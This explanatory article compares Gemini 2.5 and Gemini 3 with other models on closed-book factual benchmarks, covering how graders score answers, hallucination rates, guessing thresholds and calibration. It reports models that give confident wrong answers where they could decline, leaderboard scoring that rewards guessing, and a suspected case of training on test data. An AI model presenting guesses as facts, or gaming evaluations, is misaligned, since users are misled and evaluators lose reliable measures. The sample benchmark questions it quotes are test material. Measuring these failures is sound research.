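# Rising closed-book accuracy and persistent wrong answers in Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3

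## How closed-book tests count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. In training, a model also retains facts, such as birth dates, prize winners and section numbers of statutes. Researchers test how many facts a model has retained by asking closed-book questions, short factual questions that it must answer from memory, without web search, documents or other tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3 Pro led such tests in 2025. But on the questions they missed, they rarely declined to answer and mostly gave a wrong answer. Newer Gemini models did this much less often, but not until 2026. Researchers need to record what a model did on the questions it missed, as well as how many it got right, to tell whether a model that retains more facts is also better at recognizing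 when it lacks an answer.

Test writers keep the questions narrow so that answers are easy to mark. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI published in 2024, asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required every question to have a single answer that would not change with time, so the writers asked "which city" rather than "where", which could have more than one right answer. They also kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got it wrong. Later tests also select for difficulty. An accuracy of 50% therefore means that the model correctly answered half of a deliberately hard set, and does not measure how often it errs on everyday questions.

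SimpleQA questions are hard mainly because models must answer them without tools. When models could use tools, they scored nearly perfectly on the corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025).

### What the grader records

A language model following written instructions grades each response by comparing it with a reference answer. On SimpleQA it assigns one of three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues illustrate these with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play in the 2022 World Cup match between the Netherlands and Argentina. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a response that names both men, even if it hedges about van Dijk. A response is graded not attempted if it neither includes the reference answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know" or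 advice to look the match up online.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth grade for partly correct answers. Its example asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, while "28.0" is wrong.

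The line between a wrong answer and an abstention is partly a matter of convention. Suppose a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children and gives three different pairs of names, one of them right, without choosing between them. The original SimpleQA instructions count this as a wrong answer. Haas and colleagues changed the rule so that a response counts as an abstention unless it settles on one candidate. A hedged response that gives a single wrong name is wrong under both rules. They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range, whereas the original grader required a match to the last significant figure. Counts of wrong answers from different tests are therefore not strictly comparable, even when the grades have the same names.

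The wording of the prompt also matters. Jackson and colleagues tell the model before each question that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly, so when it gives a wrong answer on their test, it has already been explicitly invited to decline.

To check their grader, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades. Jackson and colleagues use a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades matched human ones better than those of the other models they tried, so a Google model grades the answers of Google's models.

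### Five measures from the same counts

The numbers of correct, partly correct and wrong answers are *c*, *p* and *w*, the number of abstentions is *a*, and the total number of questions is *N*. On a test without a partly correct grade, such as SimpleQA, the number of attempts is *T* = *c* + *w*.

Accuracy is *c*/*N*, the share of all questions that the model got right. Attempted accuracy is *c*/*T*, the share it got right among those it tried to answer. Wei and colleagues combine the two into an F-score, usually called F1. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that leans towards the lower of two figures:

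$$F_1 = \frac{2}{\frac{N}{c}+\frac{T}{c}} = \frac{2c}{T+N}$$

Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, *w*/(*p* + *w* + *a*). Their net score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, 100 × (*c* − *w*)/*N*, and runs from −100 to 100.

Two hypothetical models are each asked 100 questions, and neither gives any partly correct answers. Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong and abstains on 5. Model B also gets 50 right, but it gets only 10 wrong and abstains on 40.

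| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 50% | 50% |
| Attempted accuracy | c / T | 52.6% | 83.3% |
| F1 | 2c / (T + N) | 51.3% | 62.5% |
| Hallucination rate | w / (p + w + a) | 90% | 20% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) / N | 5 | 40 |

Accuracy cannot tell the two apart. F1 puts 11 points between them, the net score 35 and the hallucination rate 70.

The hallucination rate is the easiest of the five to misread. Model A's 90% means that when it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one nine times in ten. The share of its attempted answers that are wrong is 47% (45 of 95). Because the formula leaves out correct answers, the rate can also stay the same while a model improves. Suppose a later version of Model A correctly answers 20 more questions, 18 that it used to get wrong and 2 that it used to decline. It now has 70 right, 27 wrong and 3 abstentions.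 Accuracy has risen from 50% to 70%, the net score has risen from 5 to 43, and the number of wrong answers has fallen by two fifths, but the hallucination rate is still 90% (27 of 30).

### When a guess pays

Each measure also has a guessing threshold. If a model has no firm answer to a question and can either abstain or make a guess with a chance *q* of being right, the threshold is the value of *q* above which guessing raises the expected score.

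Accuracy gives no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore zero, because even a very unlikely guess slightly raises the expected score.

F1 takes a short calculation. A guess adds one to the number of attempts whether it turns out right or wrong, and on average it adds *q* to the number of correct answers. The number of questions stays the same. The guess pays if

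$$\frac{2(c+q)}{T+1+N} > \frac{2c}{T+N}$$

which simplifies to *q* > *c*/(*T* + *N*), and the right-hand side is exactly half of F1. For Model A that comes to 25.6%, for Model B to 31.3%. Because F1 never exceeds 1, the threshold never exceeds one half, and this is the weakness that Wei and colleagues concede in their own measure: a model that is more than 50% sure always gains by answering. The formula is less forgiving than their version of the point, since the threshold sinks as the model gets worse. A model with an F1 of 10% gains from any guess with better than one chance in twenty.

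Under the net score, a guess earns one point with probability *q* and loses one with probability 1 − *q*. The expected gain is 2*q* − 1, which is positive only when *q* is above one half, whatever the model's record so far. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, the threshold is *k*/(1 + *k*). Wei and colleagues discuss a penalty of 9, which would put the threshold at 90%. Jackson and colleagues consider cutting their penalty to half a point, which would put it at a third. They consider this because a model that declines every question has a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

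Attempted accuracy and the hallucination rate favour abstaining more strongly. A guess is expected to raise attempted accuracy only if its chance of being right exceeds the model's current score, so Model B does better to decline any question it is less than 83.3% sure of. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 99 would score 100%. No guess can lower the hallucination rate, because a wrong guess adds to the wrong answers and a correct one shrinks the denominator, which is the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. If Model B turned one of its 40 abstentions into a correct answer, its hallucination rate would rise from 20% to 20.4%. Both measures can therefore mislead unless they are read alongside accuracy.

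If Model B guesses on all 40 questions it had declined and gets 16 of them right, it has 66 right and 34 wrong. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 66%, and its F1 from 62.5% to 66%. Its net score falls from 40 to 32, and its hallucination rate rises from 20% to 100%. The guesses were right 40% of the time, which is above the threshold for F1 and below the one for the net score. Tuning a model for accuracy or F1 will teach it to guess on such questions, while tuning for the net score would teach it to decline them.

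### Calibration and discrimination

A threshold only helps a model that can estimate its own chance of being right. A model is well calibrated if these estimates match its results on average, so that about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Wei and colleagues measured the calibration of OpenAI's models in two ways. They asked the models to state a confidence percentage with each answer, and they asked the same question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the measure of confidence. Accuracy rose with confidence on both measures, but the stated percentages were consistently too high.

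Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and a calibrated model may have none. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no information about which answers are wrong.

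A model that is 60% confident in every answer has no basis for choosing which of 100 questions to decline, so it can only answer all or none of them. If it answers all of them, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net score of 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. A second model would also get 60 right if it answered everything, but its confidence varies. It is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% confident in the other 40, of which 6 are right. It is just as well calibrated as the first model, but it can decline the 40 doubtful questions, giving up 6 right answers and avoiding 34 wrong ones. Its net score is then 48 and its hallucination rate 13%. Both models estimate their overall error rate correctly, but only the second model's confidence helps identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

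Poor calibration is easier to fix than confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is 99% sure of every right answer and 95% sure of every wrong one is badly overconfident, but it would make no errors if it abstained whenever its confidence was below 97%. If it were equally sure of its right and wrong answers, no cut-off could separate them.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Yona and colleagues reviewed published values for factual questions and found them mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that errs on 25% of its answers. To bring its errors down to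 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only from 0.95 upwards. Real models may distribute their confidence differently from the simulated one, but these losses suggest why a developer might prefer to let a model guess.

Closed-book tests record whether a model answered each question correctly, answered it wrongly or abstained, but they do not measure its confidence. Model A could give the same 45 wrong answers whether it cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, or it can but guesses anyway because its training rewarded guessing.

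### The Gemini models

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and a preview of the smaller, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash in April. Both became generally available in June 2025. Google released previews of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, according to the release notes for its developer interface (Google, 2026). On 9 March 2026 Google shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a test run under the old name after that date measures the newer model.

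Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October 2026. Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, at first only for selected cybersecurity defenders, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). Google released it more widely, to paying subscribers and developers, on 10 November, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026).

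## Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI published SimpleQA on 30 October 2024 as a harder successor to two older sets of factual questions, TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019). *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) calls both saturated, meaning that leading models scored so high on them that their results no longer showed which was better.

OpenAI had people it calls AI trainers browse the web and write SimpleQA's questions, each with an answer and a link to a page that supported it. OpenAI used ChatGPT to check the drafts and sent back any that broke the rules, for instance by leaving out a unit. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers agreed and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

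To estimate how many faulty questions remained in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of its questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. They read all 56 and attributed 15 to grader errors, 13 to trainer errors and 28 to problems in the questions. For example, reputable websites disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. The team estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty, which is far too few to explain why a model misses half of the set.

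The team screened each question for difficulty using four trial responses, most of them from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, it replaced one of these with a response from the weaker GPT-3.5, so that some questions would be easier and the test could also rank small models. If a trainer writes ten questions and GPT-4 gets eight right, only the other two can enter the test, and GPT-4's score on those two is a poor guide to how it would do on all ten.

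The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, overlooked this in a report on the test and later published a correction. Many of the questions are also unlike anything most people would ask, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season.

Because the trainers had selected questions against OpenAI's own models, Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models and found that the questions were hard for them too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, and GPT-4o got 38.2%. But Claude declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%, so Claude answered 36.1% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4o 60.8%. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest F1 of the eight models tested, 44.8.

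Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives scores on the original SimpleQA of 24.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 29.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 54.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26.9%, slightly below Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it replaced. It did much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 11.0% against 5.1%. Better reasoning evidently did not improve recall, at least in the smaller model.

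### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research published SimpleQA Verified in September 2025. They said SimpleQA had wrong reference answers, too many similar questions and an uneven spread of topics. They removed more than three quarters of the questions in stages and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 after each stage.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
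|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' opt-outs | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Reconcile sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Reconcile sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
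| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first three cuts reduce repetition. SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, probably because one trainer had found a convenient formula for writing them. The team used a Gemini model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed some of the questions whose embeddings were too close together. The team then compared the questions' wording to catch smaller groups, such as eight questions about the codes of India's regional transport offices.

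In the opt-out step, the team removed 809 questions, regardless of quality, because the owners of their reference pages had signaled that they did not want those pages used for AI training. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic let website owners send this signal.

The next step was to balance the types of answer. Dates were the answer to 32.8% of SimpleQA's questions, so a model that was weak on dates scored much lower. Dates make up 22% of answers in the finished set, according to notes on *SimpleQA Verified* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test independently of Google.

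To reconcile sources, the team compared the original reference pages with what search-equipped models found. They corrected answers where they could and dropped ambiguous questions, as well as numeric questions whose sources differed from the reference answer by more than 5%. They then set an acceptable range for each remaining numeric answer. Small counts still require an exact match, medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1% either way (8,199 to 8,365 for a reference answer of 8,282), and very large ones by about 5%.

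This cleaning had made the test easier, so the team removed 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly. Earlier, when choosing which of several similar questions to keep, they had preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. SimpleQA Verified therefore favours hard questions from a set that OpenAI had already selected for difficulty.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was almost the same on SimpleQA Verified as on SimpleQA, but only because gains and losses during the revision cancelled out. It rose by 4.4 points between the balancing step and the last cut, and 1.9 of those points came from accepting near misses on numbers. The last cut lowered it by 2.8 points. The close match therefore depends a good deal on how hard the team decided to make the final set.

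Haas and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for the grader. They had it mark each response in a sample ten times, and then they read the responses whose marks varied most. Much of the variation came from longer replies. Some added correct but unrequested details, and others refused politely without ever saying "I don't know". In the new instructions, they told the grader to judge only the part of a reply that answers the question, and they added more examples of refusals so that it would be less likely to count a refusal as a wrong answer.

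Haas and colleagues give the grader more than a thousand words of instructions but describe none for the models being tested, which answered the questions with their standard settings. The models were therefore neither invited to abstain, as they are on AA-Omniscience, nor warned against it.

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer when given no instructions. When Epoch AI asked the questions alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Across the models it re-tested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI's newer scores are therefore a better measure of recall, but they show almost nothing about abstention.

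### The results

Haas and colleagues tested 13 models, and the table lists ten of them in order of F1. The wrong-answer and hallucination-rate columns are calculated from their accuracy and abstention figures. All numbers are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Abstention | Attempted accuracy | F1 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 98 |
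| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 89 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 | 33.9 | 33.3 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 96 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 24.6 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 66.1 | 36.9 | 18.7 | 24 |
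| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2 | 73.8 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 82 |

Of the 1,000 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 553 correctly and 436 wrongly, and declined 11.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly the same F1 but very different numbers of wrong answers. Flash answered nearly every question and got 691 wrong. Claude Opus 4 answered about a third of the questions and got 163 wrong, but it also had 86 fewer correct answers than Flash.

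When Claude Opus 4 answered a question, it was right 54.1% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered almost three times as many questions. A user therefore has about the same reason to trust an answer from either model. Claude Opus 4's hallucination rate was 20% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 98%, almost entirely because Claude declined to answer far more often.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of wrong answers

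Google has also published a second accuracy figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro on this test. Google DeepMind (2025) gave it as 54.5% in December, next to the 72.1% of the newer Gemini 3 Pro. It is tempting to combine that figure with the F1 of 55.6, because accuracy and F1 together determine everything else. With *A* for accuracy and *P* for attempted accuracy, solving the F1 formula for *P* gives

$$P = \frac{F_1 \times A}{2A - F_1} = \frac{55.6 \times 54.5}{109.0 - 55.6} \approx 56.7\%$$

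The share of questions attempted is *A*/*P*, or 96.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore answered 54.5% of all questions correctly and 41.5% incorrectly, and declined the other 4.0%. By this calculation, it gave a wrong answer to 91% of the questions it did not get right (41.5 of every 45.5).

The results Haas and colleagues published in September do not match this. In them, the model attempts 98.9% of the questions and has a hallucination rate of 97.5% (436 of 447). The calculation is off because its two inputs come from separate publications, and a small mismatch between them has a large effect. When a model answers nearly every question, its F1 and accuracy are almost equal, and at Gemini 2.5 Pro's level each extra percentage point of abstention separates them by less than 0.3 points. The accuracy figures of 55.3% and 54.5% differ by only 0.8 points, about as much as one might expect from running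 the model a second time, but that is enough to change the calculated abstention share from 1% to 4%. The 97.5% figure is better because all its inputs come from the same results, so "nine in ten" slightly understates the hallucination rate.

### More reasoning and fewer abstentions

Reasoning at length before answering has not consistently led models to decline more questions. On SimpleQA in 2024, o1-mini abstained on 28.5% of questions and GPT-4o mini on 0.9%, while o1-preview abstained on 9.2% and GPT-4o on 1.0%. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models might be using their extra reasoning to recognise when they did not know an answer. However, OpenAI's next-generation reasoning model, o3, declined only 0.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified.

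An experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests that whether a reasoning model abstains may depend on how much it thinks, and not only on whether it knows the answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), researchers gave the model SimpleQA questions and told it to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They varied its thinking budget, which limits how much reasoning text it can produce before it replies. With a larger budget, the model attempted more questions and gave more wrong answers.

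The researchers then read summaries of Flash's reasoning. On a question about the size of a bail bond in 2006, the model used up a budget of 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) while still trying to recall the amount, and it abstained. With a larger budget, it kept reasoning until it believed it had confirmed the amount, then confidently gave a wrong figure. Because the examples were selected, they can't establish how many of Flash's abstentions arose this way. But they show that a model can say "I don't know" because it ran out of tokens, without having judged whether it knew the answer, and that explicitly inviting Flash to decline did not stop it from convincing itself of a wrong answer.

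### What first place in F1 shows

Among the models that Haas and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in F1, accuracy and attempted accuracy. Its net score would be 11.7, ahead of GPT-5 at 7.2, o3 at 3.9 and Claude Opus 4 at 2.9.

Google's model came first, but Google researchers made SimpleQA Verified and Google maintains the official leaderboard. The researchers' choices about which questions to keep could have favoured Google's models. The best check is the score on OpenAI's original questions, which Google did not write. Graded in the same way, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 55.1 on those questions and GPT-5 had 50.5, so Google's lead over GPT-5 was larger on the original set than on the verified one. The researchers also used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, as the grader.

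The new selection lowered F1 by 4.0 points for Claude Opus 4, 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.5 for GPT-4o, all statistically significant drops. Such drops are expected after filtering for questions that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also part of the filter, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance. These changes don't affect first place, but they are a reason for caution about small gaps further down the table.

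A bigger gap in the evidence is that Haas and colleagues did not include OpenAI's GPT-4.5 among their 13 models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro launched in March 2025, R&D World reported that it scored 52.9% on SimpleQA and GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%. Haas and colleagues describe their selection as commercially available models, which may explain the omission, but "state of the art" here means the best of those 13.

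Some models may also have seen the answers. OpenAI made SimpleQA public in 2024, and Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on material from the test. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists discouraging overfitting among the aims of SimpleQA Verified, but the new benchmark's questions are a subset of the old ones, so a model that had memorised SimpleQA's answers would do well on both. Nothing in these results suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this, though similar scores on the two sets cannot rule it out.

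Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place in F1 reveals little about whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge, because it declined so few questions that its F1 nearly equals its accuracy. Had it declined 100 of the 436 questions it got wrong, and lost no correct answers, its F1 would have risen by only 3 points, to 58.5, while its net score, which subtracts one point per wrong answer, would have nearly doubled. That penalty is mild. At any penalty above about 1.27 points, all 13 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, would score worse than a model that declined every question.

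## Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy gains on SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric

Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 72.1% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google cited the score as evidence of progress on factual accuracy in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, its November 2025 launch post. With 1,000 questions, each score has a sampling error of about three points either way, so the 17.6-point rise is far too large to be chance.

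Google DeepMind's launch table compares these scores with 34.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gaps partly reflect how willing each model is to answer, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 declines most of the questions unless the prompt tells it to guess.

Google's announcements give Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified but not its F1 or abstention rate. The model failed to answer 27.9% of the questions correctly, but it is unclear how many of these it answered wrongly and how many it declined. The closest evidence is Epoch AI's test of the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, which declined 2% of the questions. If Gemini 3 Pro declined the same share, it answered 25.9% of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly) was 93%.

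Google has withdrawn the Gemini 3 Pro preview from its API, so nobody can check this guess there now. *DialToM* (2026), a study of how well models forecast conversations, warns that its Gemini 3 Pro results can no longer be directly replicated for the same reason. Google did publish abstention figures for both generations on another closed-book test, FACTS Parametric.

### How Google built FACTS Parametric

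FACTS Parametric is one of four tests in a suite that Google released on 9 December 2025, three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro. Google runs the suite with Kaggle, a data-science platform it owns. The other three tests cover questions about images, questions that need web search, and answers that must stay faithful to a supplied document. "Parametric" refers to a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold whatever facts the model retains. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions. Google published half of them, and Kaggle keeps the other half private so that developers cannot train on them.

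For *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) started with questions that reflected the interests of many users, then picked those on the least frequent topics, since popular topics tend to be easy. Many of the resulting questions read like search queries, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan) or what the boiling point of triphosgene is (206 °C, with anything from 203 accepted). They then used language models to remove questions without a single short answer that would stay the same over time, and excluded yes-or-no questions, which a model could guess.

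Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search, next drafted an answer to every question. The team kept a question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported the draft. Developers almost certainly train their models on Wikipedia, so when a model misses one of these questions, the fact was probably in its training data and the model failed to retain or retrieve it. SimpleQA's answers can come from any website, so a model may miss a question because its training data never included the page.

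To make FACTS Parametric difficult, the team had five open-weight models answer candidate questions from memory and kept only those that all five got wrong. It used open-weight models so that the filter would not disadvantage any particular proprietary model on the leaderboard. SimpleQA Verified offers less protection against this bias because its makers preferred questions that earlier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had missed.

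Three outside annotators then checked each question and its draft answer against the web and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. They could propose corrections, which a new annotator had to approve. The team discarded any question for which the annotators found no supporting Wikipedia page.

The grading follows the SimpleQA scheme but adds an "unknown" label for responses that the grader cannot confidently match against the reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only grader, grades each response three times, and the team averages the results.

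### Results for both generations

The table gives Cheng and colleagues' published results for 15 models, in order of F1. The wrong-answer and hallucination-rate columns are calculated from their accuracy and abstention figures, with the very few "unknown" responses counted as wrong. All numbers are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Abstention | Attempted accuracy | F1 | Hallucination rate |
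|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 34.9 | 1.9 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 95 |
| Grok 4 | 58.5 | 33.6 | 7.9 | 63.6 | 60.9 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 70 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 1.9 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 44.7 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 52.5 | 92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 11.3 | 48.7 | 45.8 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.2 | 36.9 | 29.9 | 47.4 | 39.0 | 55 |
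| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9 | 39.8 | 31.3 | 42.2 | 34.3 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 55.5 | 14.0 | 35.5 | 32.8 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 64.3 | 5.1 | 32.3 | 31.4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.3 | 34.6 | 45.1 | 37.2 | 26.3 | 43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 24.2 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 20.4 | 69.1 | 10.5 | 22.9 | 21.6 | 87 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7 | 69.9 | 14.4 | 18.4 | 16.9 | 83 |

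Accuracy rose by 13.2 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and wrong answers fell from about 734 to 467. The share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro declined about 40 of the 2,104 questions and Gemini 3 Pro about 29, a difference small enough to be chance. Each model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on roughly 19 of every 20 questions it did not get right. Attempted accuracy rose by 13.1 points, almost exactly as much as accuracy. It would have risen more if Gemini 3 Pro had also become better at declining the questions it was going to miss.

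Gemini declines more often when it can search the web. On FACTS Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 12.6% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4%. Abstentions made up about a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures there, compared with about a twentieth when it answered from memory, although the questions and graders differed, so the figures are not exactly comparable. One possible reason is that a failed search gives the model a clear sign that it lacks the answer.

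The gain in recall did not extend to all kinds of factual accuracy. On the document test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, down from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%, a drop larger than the margins of error. The two models were level on questions about images. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) highlights the two tests that improved most, search and closed-book recall.

### Why o3 and GPT-5 change places

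OpenAI's o3 scored 57.0% on accuracy and GPT-5 scored 55.7%, but GPT-5 led on attempted accuracy, 64.3% to 58.2%. The order reverses entirely because GPT-5 abstained more often. Of the 2,104 questions, o3 got about 1,199 right and 865 wrong and declined 40, while GPT-5 got about 1,172 right and 652 wrong and declined 280. GPT-5 therefore had about 27 fewer right answers and 213 fewer wrong ones.

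If GPT-5 had guessed on all 280 questions that it declined and got one in ten right, it would have had 1,200 right answers and slightly higher accuracy than o3, but its attempted accuracy would have fallen to 57%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under plain accuracy, yet they make accuracy their main measure. The overall FACTS score is the average accuracy on the four tests, so a developer aiming for the top of this leaderboard has no reason to train a model to decline.

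GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same attempted accuracy, although Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 7.5 percentage points more of the questions correctly. GPT-5 mini had a higher attempted accuracy than GPT-5.1 but answered barely a third as many questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest attempted accuracy even though it declined almost no questions.

A new generation does not always give more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 14.0% of the questions, down from 29.9% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.1, but it did not answer more of them correctly, and the share of wrong answers rose from 36.9% to 55.5%. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 12.5 points lower than GPT-5's.

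### What Google has disclosed about the cause

Google has published little about why Gemini 3 Pro recalls more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, so Google trained it anew. The card attributes part of the general improvement to changes in the architecture but does not specify which changes improved which skills. It lists the kinds of training data (web documents, code, images, audio, video, licensed data, user data and synthetic data) and gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff. It does not give the number of parameters or a hallucination rate, and notes only that the model may hallucinate, as other such models do.

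The card also describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture of experts, a model that processes each piece of text with only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. This design lets developers add parameters without a matching rise in the computation needed for each answer. The card doesn't specify whether Google used it to make Gemini 3 Pro larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a later filing for European regulators, does not show how much more data Google used. It reports the amount of text only as one of three bands, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so two models trained on very different amounts of text could fall into the same band.

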